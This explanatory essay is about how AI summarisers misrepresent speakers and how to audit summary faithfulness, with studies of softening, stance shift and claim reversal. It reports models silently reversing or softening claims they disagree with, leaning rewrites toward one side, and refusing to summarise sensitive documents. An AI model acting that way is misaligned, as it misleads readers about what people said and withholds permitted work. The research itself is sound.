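# Misleading paraphrase by AI systems, and how to audit the faithfulness of summaries

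## What a faithful paraphrase is, and the ways one can mislead

A paraphrase restates in new words what someone said or wrote. A summary does the same but also leaves things out. Minute-takers, reporters and interpreters have long done this work. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now do a good deal of it, condensing meetings, debates and long documents. The source is the speech, transcript or text being paraphrased. Many readers never look at the source, so they rely on the paraphrase to know what the speaker said. If it misleads them, they may hold the speaker to a promise she never made or fail to notice a threat. Auditing a paraphrase means comparing it with its source by a fixed procedure and recording where they differ.

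An invented remark will serve to show what can go wrong. A town councillor speaks before the vote on the annual budget, which includes money for a clinic and on which the council has held a public consultation:

> "I'll vote for the budget tonight, but only because the clinic money is in it. Take that out and I'm against. And the consultation was a sham."

### Faithful to the source, true of the world

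A paraphrase is faithful if it contains only what its source contains, at the same strength, under the same conditions and attributed to the same speaker. Faithfulness is separate from factuality, which is whether a statement is true, regardless of the source. "The consultation ran for six weeks" may be true, but it would be unfaithful in a summary of the councillor's remarks because she did not say it. If she called the consultation a sham, a summary that reports this is faithful even if the consultation was well run.

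*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) drew this distinction for machine summaries. In one of its examples, a system summarised a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London and added that the election was in 2016. The year is correct, but the article does not give it. Researchers had not settled whether a summary may contain such additions, and Maynez and colleagues favoured allowing them where they improve the summary. BBC journalists often made similar additions in their own one-sentence introductions to articles. This seems reasonable for a news digest, at least in principle, though over 90% of the material that the systems of 2020 added from outside the article was wrong. The case is much weaker for reported speech. If a summary of the councillor's remarks includes a true fact that she never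 mentioned, it credits her with knowledge or an argument that she may not have had.

In an American case, a broadcast had used a clip in which a man named Price seemed to boast of his riches, but in the original sermon he was speaking as a hypothetical character. According to LexPlug's *Price v. Stossel*, a brief of the case, the trial court compared the clip with Price's real wealth and found it substantially true. The appeal court held that the clip should have been compared with the sermon, and that it misrepresented what Price had said there even though every word was his.

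### What the words mean and what the speaker meant

The philosopher Paul Grice distinguished what a sentence means by convention from what a speaker intends to convey by it on a particular occasion. The second, called speaker's meaning, can go well beyond the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005) gives the example "He has not been convicted of a crime yet". The sentence means only that he has had no conviction so far, but in many settings hearers would take the speaker to imply that he has committed a crime and will be convicted.

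Conversational implicature is Grice's term for what a hearer can work out from the way someone says something. Suppose one driver mentions that she is low on petrol, and another replies that there is a station around the corner. She infers that the station is open, because the reply would be pointless if he thought it was shut, but he hasn't said so. He could add that he doesn't know whether it is open without contradicting himself, and a report that he "said the station was open" would then be plainly wrong.

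When a speaker's words and meaning differ, a faithful report has to follow the meaning. The councillor's "Take that out" is grammatically an order, but nobody in the chamber would hear it as one. A reporter who wrote that she told colleagues to take the clinic money out would have kept her words and reversed her position. The same applies to sarcasm. *On an Alleged Connection between Indirect Speech and Theory of Meaning* (Cappelen and Lepore, 1997) discusses someone who leaves an awful philosophy talk and remarks, in a heavily sarcastic tone, that it was "really good". Reporting that he said the talk was really good would misrepresent him, at least to anyone who wants to know what the audience thought. An accurate report would be that he said he didn't like it much. But a reporter who has to infer the meaning can infer the wrong one, and the task requires some interpretive charity, the habit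 of preferring a reading on which the speaker makes sense.

### Six faults

Each paraphrase below gets the councillor wrong in its own way.

| Fault | Faulty paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped condition | "She supports the budget." | Her support depends on the clinic money, and the dependence is gone. |
| Softened force | "She raised concerns about the consultation." | An accusation of bad faith has become a worry. |
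| False consensus | "Councillors agreed that the consultation was a sham." | One person's view has become the view of a group. |
| Lost attribution | "The budget goes to a vote tonight after a sham consultation." | Her opinion now stands as a fact, with nobody's name on it. |
| Invented quotation | She said: "I cannot back a budget that abandons our clinic." | The gist is close, but she never spoke the sentence. |
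| Hardened claim | "She vowed to bring down any budget without the clinic money." | A statement about her own vote has become a campaign. |

Published lists classify these errors differently, but the errors do occur in real tools. In July and August 2025, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025, *Not Wrong, But Untrue*) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool for querying one's own documents) questions about 300 documents on the American TikTok litigation. Several answers contained fabricated quotations, which a text search can catch. A more typical error was to present a senator's opinion from a hearing as an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Hagar and colleagues found such errors harder to spot than a wrong name or date because they sound plausible.

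Several of the faults also cause a stance shift, a change in how much the councillor seems to support or oppose the budget. "She supports the budget" makes her sound more favourable than she was, and the vow to bring budgets down makes her sound more hostile. If a summariser's shifts go in both directions about equally, its readers get an imprecise picture of the debate. If they go mostly in one direction, the summariser has a directional bias, and a reader of many summaries will get the wrong idea of the whole council, even if no single summary looks bad.

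### Defensible sentence by sentence

A paraphrase can mislead even if no single sentence in it has any of these faults. Suppose a summary reads: "The councillor will vote for the budget tonight. The clinic money in it matters to her. She also commented on the consultation." Her remark entails each of these sentences; that is, if she meant what she said, they are true. But a reader who sees only the summary will picture a contented supporter with little objection to the process.

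The reader's inference is reasonable. One of Grice's maxims of conversation is to be as informative as the exchange requires, and hearers rely on speakers to follow it. John Stuart Mill had made the point a century earlier, in a passage that *Saying, meaning, and implicating* quotes. If I tell you that I saw some of your children today, you may infer that I did not see them all, because I would most likely have said so if I had. Readers of a summary likewise assume that if the councillor had threatened to vote against, the summary would have mentioned it.

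The research literature itself contains an example. Maynez and colleagues reported hallucinated content, meaning content that the article does not support, in more than 70% of the single-sentence summaries they examined. *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* (2026) gives their finding as "over 30%". This is literally true, but it will leave readers thinking the problem was less than half as common as it was. The same passage also overstates the finding that ROUGE, a score based on shared words, correlates less with faithfulness than measures built on entailment do. It says that ROUGE scores "do not correlate" with faithfulness. Nothing suggests that a language model was involved in either error, and people make such errors without one.

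A check that looks for support in the source for each sentence of a summary will pass the contented-supporter version. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) is a method for detecting omissions, which such a check misses because an omitted fact leaves nothing in the output to verify. It treats a missing condition as incompleteness, like a missing decision or number. There is reason to distinguish a missing condition from a missing point, though. If a summary leaves out the remark about the consultation altogether, this lowers its coverage, the share of the source's important points that it reports. If it leaves out "only because the clinic money is in it", the remaining sentence is stronger than anything she said, which makes the summary less faithful.

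A better test compares what readers believe after a paraphrase with what the original supports. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What's Left Unsaid?*, studied news previews, the headline and picture that people see on social media before they click. They call a preview misleading if what a reader gathers from it differs substantially from what the full article supports, even if the preview contains no false statement. In their example, the preview presents an operation as a crackdown on illegal actors, while the article focuses on public worry that it was hitting ordinary immigrants. They used language models in place of readers to build their test set, and human annotators who checked the verdicts agreed with more than 94% of them. By the same test, the paraphrase of the councillor is misleading if it leaves a stranger with a belief about her that her actual words don't support.

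### How much change a report allows

A reporter can be faithful without keeping the speaker's words. An indirect report, the "she said that ..." form, conveys what someone said without claiming to reproduce the wording. Cappelen and Lepore argued against the assumption that such a report is true only when the clause after "that" has the same content as the original utterance. If a man says that he bought a pair of shoes and then ate lunch, it is correct to report that he said he bought a pair of shoes. If a president describes his economic programme at length, a journalist can truly write that he says he'll cut taxes, even if he never used those words. If a professor, asked whether Alice passed, answers that he didn't fail any students, we can report that he said Alice passed. Cappelen and Lepore conjecture that for any word in any utterance, some true report of the utterance omits that word.

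A paraphrase can also mislead when it has the same content as the original. If someone says that a fortnight is two weeks, reporting that he said two weeks are two weeks makes him look foolish. They explain that a reporter tells one audience about one act of speech, in a setting different from the speaker's, and that whether the report is correct depends partly on that audience.

Philosophers dispute how far this goes. *Semantic theory and indirect speech* (1998) argues, against Cappelen and Lepore, that what a sentence means is still tied to what a person literally says when uttering it literally. Cappelen and Lepore had already considered restricting the claim to what is "literally" said, but thought that people ordinarily use the word only to ask for a direct quotation. If every remark has a literal core, someone auditing a summary can check a paraphrase against that core once for all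 readers; otherwise, she first has to ask whom the paraphrase is for.

The councillor's case suggests that whether an omission misleads depends on what the reader needs to know. "She said she will vote for the budget tonight" leaves out her condition that the clinic money stay in. A resident who wants to know whether the budget will pass has what he needs, but a colleague drafting an amendment to remove the clinic money would wrongly count on her vote. The report about the shoes could leave out the lunch because the lunch had no bearing on the purchase.

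People disagree about lost attribution for a similar reason. In *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) found it in 20.8% of 192 summaries that Llama 3.3 70B wrote of conversations between people and chatbots. They call it "viewpoint distortion" and don't class it with the other errors, because they think it is acceptable when little is at stake but a problem when, say, a bank's agent is talking to a client.

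Parliaments have written such distinctions into their rules. The Speaker's statement in Hansard's *Official Report*, the record of the British Parliament, cites a standard under which editors may cut repetitions and correct obvious mistakes but must leave out "nothing that adds to the meaning of the speech". Under the Parliament of Australia's *Hansard Mission Statement*, editors should lightly edit chamber speeches for clarity, keep a more strictly verbatim record of politically sensitive subjects, and by and large preserve committee witnesses' exact words, even confusing ones.

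Quotation marks give a writer less freedom to change the wording, though how much less is also disputed. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued over a New Yorker article, saying the writer had altered his words inside quotation marks. Dissenting in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc* at the court of appeals, Judge Kozinski wrote that the marks represent the speaker's own words "or something very close to them". He accused the majority of accepting any rational interpretation of what the speaker had said. The U.S. Supreme Court held in *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine, Inc., et al* (1991) that a deliberate alteration does not amount to knowing falsehood in libel law unless it materially changes what the statement conveys. That test determines when a writer is liable, and an auditor can reasonably be stricter. The auditor can mark the invented clinic quotation as a fault even though its gist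 is nearly right, since a reader may repeat it as the councillor's own words.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Philosophy of language can help define a misreport, but it can't be used to measure how often models produce one. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary one feature of the source or the instructions and hold the rest constant, can show what causes an error, though often on texts that people wouldn't encounter in practice. Comparing summaries with their sources gives error rates, which apply to the models and texts sampled and depend on what the annotators count as an error. Hagar and colleagues had one person annotate 40 answers, and they warn that their sample shows patterns but not precise error rates. A published case proves that an error reached readers, but seldom shows whether a person or a model made it. Studies of readers show whether people notice errors.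 Automatic scores can cover thousands of summaries, but each reflects only what its formula measures. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that two common similarity scores fall more when a summary changes the wording than when it omits a speaker or attributes a remark to the wrong one.

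## Why a model reports the likely or the favourable reading

Anyone who reports a speaker's meaning has to infer it from the words, and the inference depends partly on what people usually mean. This is how listeners cope with slips of the tongue and bad phone lines. But a summariser that relies too heavily on what people usually mean will misreport an unusual remark as something more common.

### Interpretation as inference

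Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising a belief in the light of evidence, describes how a listener should weigh the two:

P(meaning | words) ∝ P(words | meaning) × P(meaning)

The probability that a speaker meant a certain thing, given her words, is proportional to the product of two other probabilities. The first is the probability that someone who meant that thing would use those words. The second is the prior, the probability that she would mean it, judged before she speaks.

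Suppose a manager says of a draft contract, "Don't send it to legal before Friday," when most managers in her position would want legal to see it before then. The likely reading, meaning the one most speakers would have intended, is that she wants the contract sent before Friday and her "don't" was a slip. Assume that 5% of managers want the contract held back and that managers say the opposite of what they mean 1% of the time. Out of 10,000 managers, 500 want it held back, and 495 of them say so. The other 9,500 want it sent, but 95 of them say "don't" by mistake. So of the 590 managers who say "don't send it", 495, or 84%, mean it. Her words are strong enough evidence to outweigh the prior, and it would be a mistake to report that she wants the contract sent.

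The answer changes quickly as the unusual wish becomes rarer.

| Managers who want the contract held back | Chance that one who says "don't send it" means it | More probable reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | Hold it back |
| 1% | 50% | Neither |
| 0.5% | 33% | Send it |

The two readings are equally likely when the unusual wish is as rare as the slip. If the wish is rarer, a listener who wants to be right as often as possible should assume that the manager misspoke.

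In the 0.5% case, a reporter who writes down only the more probable reading will write that the manager wants the contract sent, whatever she says. Across 10,000 managers he is wrong about 50 times, while a colleague who trusts the words is wrong about 100 times, because 100 managers misspeak. But the first reporter is wrong about all 50 managers who wanted the contract held back, and his colleague gets only about one in a hundred of them wrong. Nobody can learn from the first reporter's minutes which contracts to hold back. People often read minutes to learn of such exceptions, because staff would have done the usual thing without an instruction.

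The summariser may also be using the wrong prior. A manager who asks for a delay may know that the other side is about to withdraw, and the request may be quite common among managers in that situation. A summariser that knows only how managers behave in general will treat her as a rare case. Speakers usually know more about their circumstances than the person or system summarising them, so an odd remark is often a sign of odd circumstances. The summariser can report both readings, as in "She said not to send it before Friday, though she may have meant the opposite." This adds only a few words, and the reader can then ask her what she meant.

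Language models may lean towards the likely reading because developers first train them to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, across a huge quantity of text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that this training would make models sensitive to how probable the correct answer was as a piece of text and, to a lesser degree, to how probable the input was. They expected this even in tasks where probability shouldn't matter, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that experiments on a range of models and tasks confirmed the prediction about answers, with models doing better when the right answer was a probable string of words.

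A faithful summary of an improbable remark is also fairly improbable, which gives some reason to expect models to misreport such remarks. But a sentence can have probable wording and still express an improbable meaning. For example, "Don't send it to legal before Friday" is ordinary English, though few managers would give that instruction.

### The case for charity, and its limits

The favourable reading is the one that makes a speaker seem most reasonable, polite or coherent. It is often also the likely reading, because most people are reasonable most of the time. But if a man known for insulting his colleagues makes an ambiguous remark, the likely reading is an insult and the favourable one is a clumsy joke.

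The principle of charity is a philosophical defence of favourable readings. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary or an interpreter. Quine thought that if her translation has the speakers asserting obvious falsehoods, she should doubt the translation before she doubts the speakers. Donald Davidson extended the idea to all understanding of speech, even between people who share a language. A listener doesn't know at first what a speaker believes or what his words mean, and needs each to work out the other. Davidson proposed that the listener assume the speaker is right about most things, by the listener's own standards, and interpret his words on that assumption.

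In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a companion calls it a "yawl". Ketches and yawls are both two-masted sailing boats, but they differ in where the smaller mast stands. If the companion has good eyesight and a clear view, the best guess is that he can see what kind of boat it is and uses "yawl" for what other people call a ketch. Davidson considers such charity necessary, because without a good deal of it nobody could understand anyone.

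Davidson asks the listener to find the speaker right in most matters, but the speaker may still be wrong in any one of them, so the principle supports favourable paraphrase less than it may seem to. Even where charity gives the correct understanding, a report may need to contain something else. "He admired the ketch" conveys what the companion meant but doesn't help someone deciding whether to let him write the boat catalogue. People often read a report to judge whether a speaker was well informed, civil or coherent, and a favourable paraphrase settles that before they can judge. The listener also decides what is right by his own standard, so an interpreter who keeps charitably correcting people will correct them towards his own opinions.

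Critics made a similar complaint about journalists during the 2024 American presidential campaign, accusing them of "sanewashing" Donald Trump by reporting the coherent parts of what he said and passing over the rest. Harrington, Chorazy and Graham, media researchers at Queensland University of Technology, recount the best-known case. On 5 September 2024, after a speech on economic policy, someone asked Trump how he would make childcare more affordable. His 374-word answer wandered from Senator Marco Rubio to taxes on foreign goods. The *New York Times* led its report with his plan for a government efficiency commission and mentioned his "jumbled and meandering answer" once, in the 24th paragraph.

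Harrington and colleagues compared the text of two Trump speeches with hundreds of news articles about them, and found some support for the charge. Reporters tended to focus on one or two topics and to describe them in language quite unlike his. But they were inconsistent: they largely passed over the childcare answer but were much readier to discuss a crude remark he made about the golfer Arnold Palmer at a rally in Pennsylvania. Many articles also commented on his way of speaking. Traditional newspapers preferred words like "meandering", while online outlets wrote "weird".

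Harrington and colleagues defend the reporters by pointing out that filtering is part of journalism and that nobody wants reporters to reprint every word a politician says. The commission in that headline became the Department of Government Efficiency, which they think mattered far more than a failed answer on childcare. This is a good defence of choosing one topic over another, but a weaker defence of a paraphrase that repairs the answer itself. If a reporter had written, "Trump said that revenue from tariffs would dwarf the cost of childcare," that would probably have been what he meant, since he compared the cost of childcare with the money he would raise by taxing foreign nations. But readers would picture a man giving a short answer to a short question. "In a long and meandering answer, he seemed to say that ..." would tell them both his point and how unclearly he made it.

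### Acting on a request and reporting a remark

The companies that build chatbots want them to interpret at least the user's own words with some charity. In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave, OpenAI asks them to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its literal wording. It also covers a case close to the manager's, in which a user "might forget a 'not'". The model should then lean towards asking before it takes any action that could have serious consequences. Where a request is ambiguous, the model should assume that the user means well and has goals like those of an average, reasonable person. These assumptions are defaults that instructions can override. OpenAI has since revised the document, and according to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified in August 2026 how models should handle false or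 unsupported premises.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), which sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for its Claude models, contains similar advice. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what people want and read their requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may well want several words, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want its content changed. Anthropic also warns Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tells it to ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Anthropic says more than OpenAI about how much to assume, and less about what sort of person to assume the user is.

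Both sets of rules are about what to do for the person making a request, which differs from reporting what a third person said. An assistant who receives the manager's message as an instruction has to do one thing or the other by Friday, and can ask her first. A model writing up the meeting doesn't have to decide, because it can record what she said and note the doubt. The request for minutes also needs interpreting, but its most plausible meaning is surely that the user wants to know what people said, odd remarks included, so a charitable reading of that request calls for a plain report of the manager's words.

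Both companies separate a user's requests from material the user pastes in. OpenAI gives quoted text no authority by default, and Anthropic wants Claude to treat instructions inside a shared email as information. These rules keep the model from obeying the manager when it should be summarising what she wrote, but they don't cover how it should paraphrase her words.

### What training could add

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to give answers that people like. In one common method, human raters or another model compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. OpenAI's notes on its model updates give an idea of the qualities it pursues. In February 2026 it made GPT-5.2 Instant "more measured and grounded in tone". In March it reduced unnecessary caveats in GPT-5.3 Instant in response to user feedback, and in May it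 made GPT-5.5 Instant easier to read. These changes seem sensible for a chatbot speaking in its own voice.

Such habits could plausibly carry over into paraphrase, though this is conjecture. A rater who compares two summaries without reading the source can judge only how well they read, and "she raised concerns about the consultation" reads better than "she called the consultation a sham". Training on the chatbot's own manner may also fail to distinguish its own statements from its reports of what others said. A model that has learned to cut its own caveats might then cut the councillor's "only because the clinic money is in it".

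Experiments have measured how much models soften other people's words and shift their stance when rewriting them, but researchers can't tell from an average shift in a finished model which part of its training caused it. To find out, they would need to give the same rude or muddled source to copies of one model from before and after the relevant training. One group has done something close to this with sources that make false or offensive claims.

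### Tests with false and improbable sources

Most of the relevant experiments test whether a model answers from what it has learned or from a text in front of it that states otherwise. A researcher might tell the model that the capital of France is London and then ask for the capital of France. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) reports that researchers in 2021 found models falling back on memorised facts in such cases. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gave 31 models a counterfactual statement, either bare or elaborated in a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. The longer version raised the probability of the answer given in the text for every model, by 0.01 to 0.57, with a median of 0.19. If summarising works the same way, a speaker who mentions something surprising once, in passing, is more likely to be misreported than one who argues for it at length.

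Two studies from autumn 2026 come closer to paraphrase, and at first sight they disagree.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues, 2026) tested how well nine open-weight models turned small sets of data into sentences. Each set held one to nine facts about Czech or Slovak matters, each with a subject, a relation and an object. The researchers made counterfactual versions by swapping in other names, places or dates of the same type, and fictional versions by using invented ones. They compared the 912 items that existed in all three versions. A model judge, Kimi K3, scored how well each output kept to its data on a scale from 1 to 5. Outputs averaged 4.49 for true data and 4.44 for counterfactual data, a smaller difference than the researchers had expected.

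They also asked each model to sort the inputs into true, counterfactual and fictional, which let them check whether a model did worse on data it had classed as false. Only the small models clearly did. The medium-sized ones scored slightly higher on inputs they had classed as counterfactual than on those they had classed as true. Still, some individual errors looked like the ones the theory predicts. Llama 4 Scout was given data that put the Battle of White Mountain in 2013 and was told to use only that data, but it wrote 1620, the correct year.

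The other study, *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026), found large effects. The researchers wrote 940 pairs of documents averaging 264 words. Each document presented a claim as the conclusion of a large research project. The two documents in a pair were identical except that one contained a claim that models accept and the other a conflicting claim. The claims covered health, science, social groups, plain facts, mathematics, and moral or political questions without an agreed answer. The researchers asked 22 models, counting versions from different stages of training, to summarise each document. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim unaltered, even if it added a separate disclaimer.

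Every model was less faithful to the documents it had reason to reject. The gap in faithfulness ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and tended to grow with model size. For Llama 3.1, it was 7.2 points with 8 billion parameters and 26.1 with 70 billion. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the widest gap, with 66.7% of its summaries faithful when it had reason to reject the claim. However, Zahraei and colleagues count refusals as unfaithful, and a refusal is unhelpful but doesn't mislead anyone about what the document claims. On the sensitive topics, Claude refused 46.6% of the time and silently reversed the claim in only 1.3% of cases, whereas a 70-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed it in 46.9%.

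Asking for reasoning before the summary often made the problem worse. Llama's gap widened from 26.1 to 40.7 points. Claude often recast the source as parody or a thought experiment, and only 10.3% of its summaries of the conflicting documents were faithful. This looks like excessive charity, in which a claim is treated as not seriously meant because it is so false. The recasting also distorted many of Claude's reports of true claims, only 42.4% of which were faithful under the same instruction.

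The two results conflict less than they seem to. An average can hide rare but complete failures. A drop of 0.05 on a five-point scale could mean that about one output in eighty fell from 5 to 1. The Czech and Slovak facts were also obscure, and even the best model sorted only 54% of the inputs correctly, against 33% for guessing, so the models often had little memory of the facts for the data to conflict with. Swapped dates are also rarely offensive or dangerous. Zahraei and colleagues found a similar pattern when they asked for a one-sentence answer from the document instead of a summary. Across 19 open-weight models, the average gap was 30.6 points on the sensitive topics, 9.5 on facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on questions without an agreed answer.

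Confidence in the size of these gaps depends partly on the judges. When Kochelka and colleagues scored the same outputs with DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, which agreed less well with human annotators, the penalty for counterfactual data was 0.177 instead of 0.049. Kimi K3 was itself more generous than the annotators, especially with true data. Zahraei and colleagues also used a model judge. Its agreement with human annotators was very high (0.952, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), so judge error is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points, though it could matter for a gap of 4.

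The near-zero result may be the most useful one for reported speech. When simply asked for a summary, every model was faithful to at least 86.6% of the documents on questions without an agreed answer. Models seem fairly unlikely to rewrite a politician's opinions in this way, and much more likely to rewrite her false or offensive factual claims. Neither study included a remark like the manager's, which is unusual but neither false nor offensive.

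Zahraei and colleagues also followed some models through training. The gap for the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 grew from 4.2 points before preference training to 31.2 afterwards. On the sensitive topics, the share of its summaries that were faithful fell from 90.9% to 36.3%, mostly because it now reversed the claim without saying so. Safety training can't fully explain this. When the researchers trained a smaller model of their own without the safety data, its faithfulness on sensitive topics rose by 7.5 points, but the overall gap only fell from 21.8 points to 20.2. Rebuilding the training pairs so that faithful summaries of the conflicting documents were the preferred ones cut the gap more, from 21.6 points to 10.7. These results show that preference training can change how a model reports other people's claims. They aren't evidence about politeness, because the documents made different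 claims in the same institutional tone.

The errors were milder with real texts. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models 328 real posts containing health misinformation, and between 37.2% and 45.7% of the summaries were unfaithful when the prompt was a plain request. Outright reversals nearly disappeared, occurring in only two of 4,592 responses. Models hedged instead, for example by changing "confirmed" to "claims". The study did not include matching posts with true information, so the models might have made some of these errors on accurate posts too.

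Telling a model to be faithful works unevenly. Kochelka and colleagues instructed their models to treat the data as authoritative, and the scores hardly changed. In the other study, such an instruction raised faithfulness by a median of 8.8 points across fifteen models but lowered it for five. Gemma 3 12B, one of the five, had often reported a claim accurately and then added a separate note that it was false. The instruction ruled out such notes by forbidding any added knowledge, opinion or judgement, and the model's faithfulness fell by 26.3 points on one group of sensitive topics. A better instruction would tell the model to report the claim as the source states it and allow it to object in a separate sentence.

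## Experiments in which models rewrite other people's words

The false claims in those tests were written in calm, institutional prose. People's writing is often rude, one-sided or clumsy, and a model rewriting it can change the tone or stance even when there is no fact to correct. Researchers have measured such changes by having models rewrite sentences from the web, Twitter posts and student essays, and comparing the results with the originals.

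### Offensive sentences, paraphrased on request

Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, started from 599 expressions, many of them slurs about race, gender or sexual orientation, that their linguists had collected from slang dictionaries and similar sources. They took 23,347 English sentences containing these expressions from a collection of web pages and gave each sentence to GPT-4o mini three times. The prompt was "Paraphrase the following sentence", with no request to soften anything. The model refused only 232 times in 70,041 attempts.

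One of the sentences asks about HIV risk. It opens by greeting someone with a homophobic slur, then crudely describes a sex act. All three paraphrases dropped the slur, and two also replaced the crude description with a clinical one. All three kept the question about risk, but someone who reads only the paraphrase can't tell how the writer addressed the other person, and so can't judge whether the greeting was abuse or a joke between friends.

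Ferrara and colleagues measured the change on a four-level scale. Level 1 is formal or polite language, and level 2 is informal but inoffensive language. Level 3, derogatory, covers insults aimed at people or groups, and level 4, taboo, covers profanity and obscenity. Ten native English speakers with a background in linguistics labelled 2,269 sentences without knowing which were paraphrases.

The average shift for a level is the mean difference between the paraphrase's level and the original's, taken over all the originals at that level:

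Δ(c) = mean of (level of paraphrase − c), for originals at level c

If three derogatory sentences come back as derogatory, informal and polite, the differences are 0, −1 and −2, and the average shift is −1.

| Level of the original | Paraphrases that stayed at that level | Average shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Formal or polite | 87.1% | +0.16 |
| 2. Informal | 51.8% | −0.38 |
| 3. Derogatory | 37.9% | −0.87 |
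| 4. Taboo | 15.6% | −1.7 |

Just over half of the taboo sentences were labeled merely informal after the model paraphrased them. Some of this movement would appear even if the model changed nothing. A sentence at the top of the scale can only move down, and if an annotator put it there by mistake, its paraphrase will probably get a lower label. But if mistakes explained all of the movement, about as many sentences should move up between any two levels as move down, and a test rejected this symmetry (p < 0.0001).

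The scale measures politeness better than changes in meaning. If the annotators had rated the councillor's "the consultation was a sham" at level 2 and "she raised concerns about the consultation" at level 1, the shift would be only −1, even though the paraphrase drops her accusation. Changing "kids" to "children" might also count as −1, but it would lose nothing important. The scale also ranks profanity above insult, although a swear word often adds only emphasis. The −1.7 therefore shows that GPT-4o mini cleaned up language thoroughly, but not how often it removed an accusation. The −0.87 for derogatory sentences is more relevant to an auditor, because those sentences were hostile to someone.

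Ferrara and colleagues attribute the softening to alignment training, which teaches a model to avoid harmful output. This is plausible, but they didn't test a version of the model without that training. They also didn't ask people to paraphrase the same sentences, and many people would leave out a slur too. GPT-4o mini dates from July 2024, so the figures may not hold for current models. The studies below include newer models but test them on stance and wording, not offensiveness, so they can't show whether the softening has weakened.

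Small models did badly at detecting the softening. Ferrara and colleagues had six open models label the same sentences, and the best matched the experts on 52%. Qwen 2.5 14B's labels showed a shift of only −0.60 for taboo sentences, so anyone using it as a judge would conclude that paraphrasing had changed the tone much less than the experts thought.

### Posts that come back more favourable

For more than two years, LinkedIn offered a now-discontinued tool for improving users' posts. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, imitated this kind of tool with eight open-weight models and one proprietary model, GPT-5.6 Luna. The models had to improve tweets for or against abortion, atheism, action on climate change, feminism, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. In a second task, they turned one-sentence arguments on eight topics, such as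 gun control and the death penalty, into posts. The instructions were to keep "the user's voice and meaning".

The researchers used embeddings to score each text's opinion from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that similar texts get similar lists. For each topic, they computed one average embedding for human texts in favour and another for human texts against, then scored a new text by how close its embedding was to each average. They did this with five embedding models and combined the scores, giving more weight to the more accurate models. The combined score correctly classified 86.6% of the tweets as in favour or against.

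The bias is the rewrite's score minus the original's. One writer tweeted that people kept asking about becoming a vicar, and was "scared it might actually happen". In Gemma 3 27B's rewrite, that fear becomes something like a calling, with the writer "half-convinced it's my destiny" and asking for prayers. The score on the atheism scale fell from 0.231 to 0.061, a bias of −0.17.

The score measures how confident the classifiers are that a text is in favour, so a rewrite that makes a supporter's position more obvious will score higher even if the position is no stronger.

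Each language model rewrote each post 15 times, five times for each of three prompts, so the 15 versions of a post aren't independent evidence. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore used a mixed-effects model, which estimates the average bias after giving each post and each prompt its own adjustment. The analysis also accounts for which side the original post took, which helps because one prompt asked for a "more engaging" post, and that invites stronger language. If a language model only made every post more emphatic, supporters' scores would rise and opponents' scores would fall, and in a balanced sample the two changes would roughly cancel. An average well away from zero therefore means that the rewrites lean to one side.

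The rewrites showed a clear bias for all but a few combinations of model and topic. Gemma 3 12B pushed tweets towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism. It did so for both Clinton and Trump, which suggests that part of the bias is a tendency to sound positive about whatever the post mentions. This can't be the whole explanation, because other biases were negative. The team's announcement, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), lists the common directions as favouring gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and opposing atheism and the death penalty.

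### The posts that changed sides

Tsirtsis and colleagues exclude from their main analysis every rewrite that took the opposite position from the original, though their appendix reports how often this happened. They reason that a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts her views. This makes sense for a writing tool, but in reported speech a reversal is the worst error, and the reader has no way to reject it.

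| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: for → against | Gemma 3 12B: against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against → for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Abortion (tweets) | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Gun control (arguments) | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
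| Death penalty (arguments) | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |

Most of these reversals go in one direction, so someone who read many rewritten posts would think feminism had far fewer opponents than it does. GPT-5.6 Luna reversed fewer posts than Gemma on most topics, and on atheism its reversals went slightly the other way. When Tsirtsis and colleagues put the reversed posts back into the analysis, the overall pattern of bias changed little.

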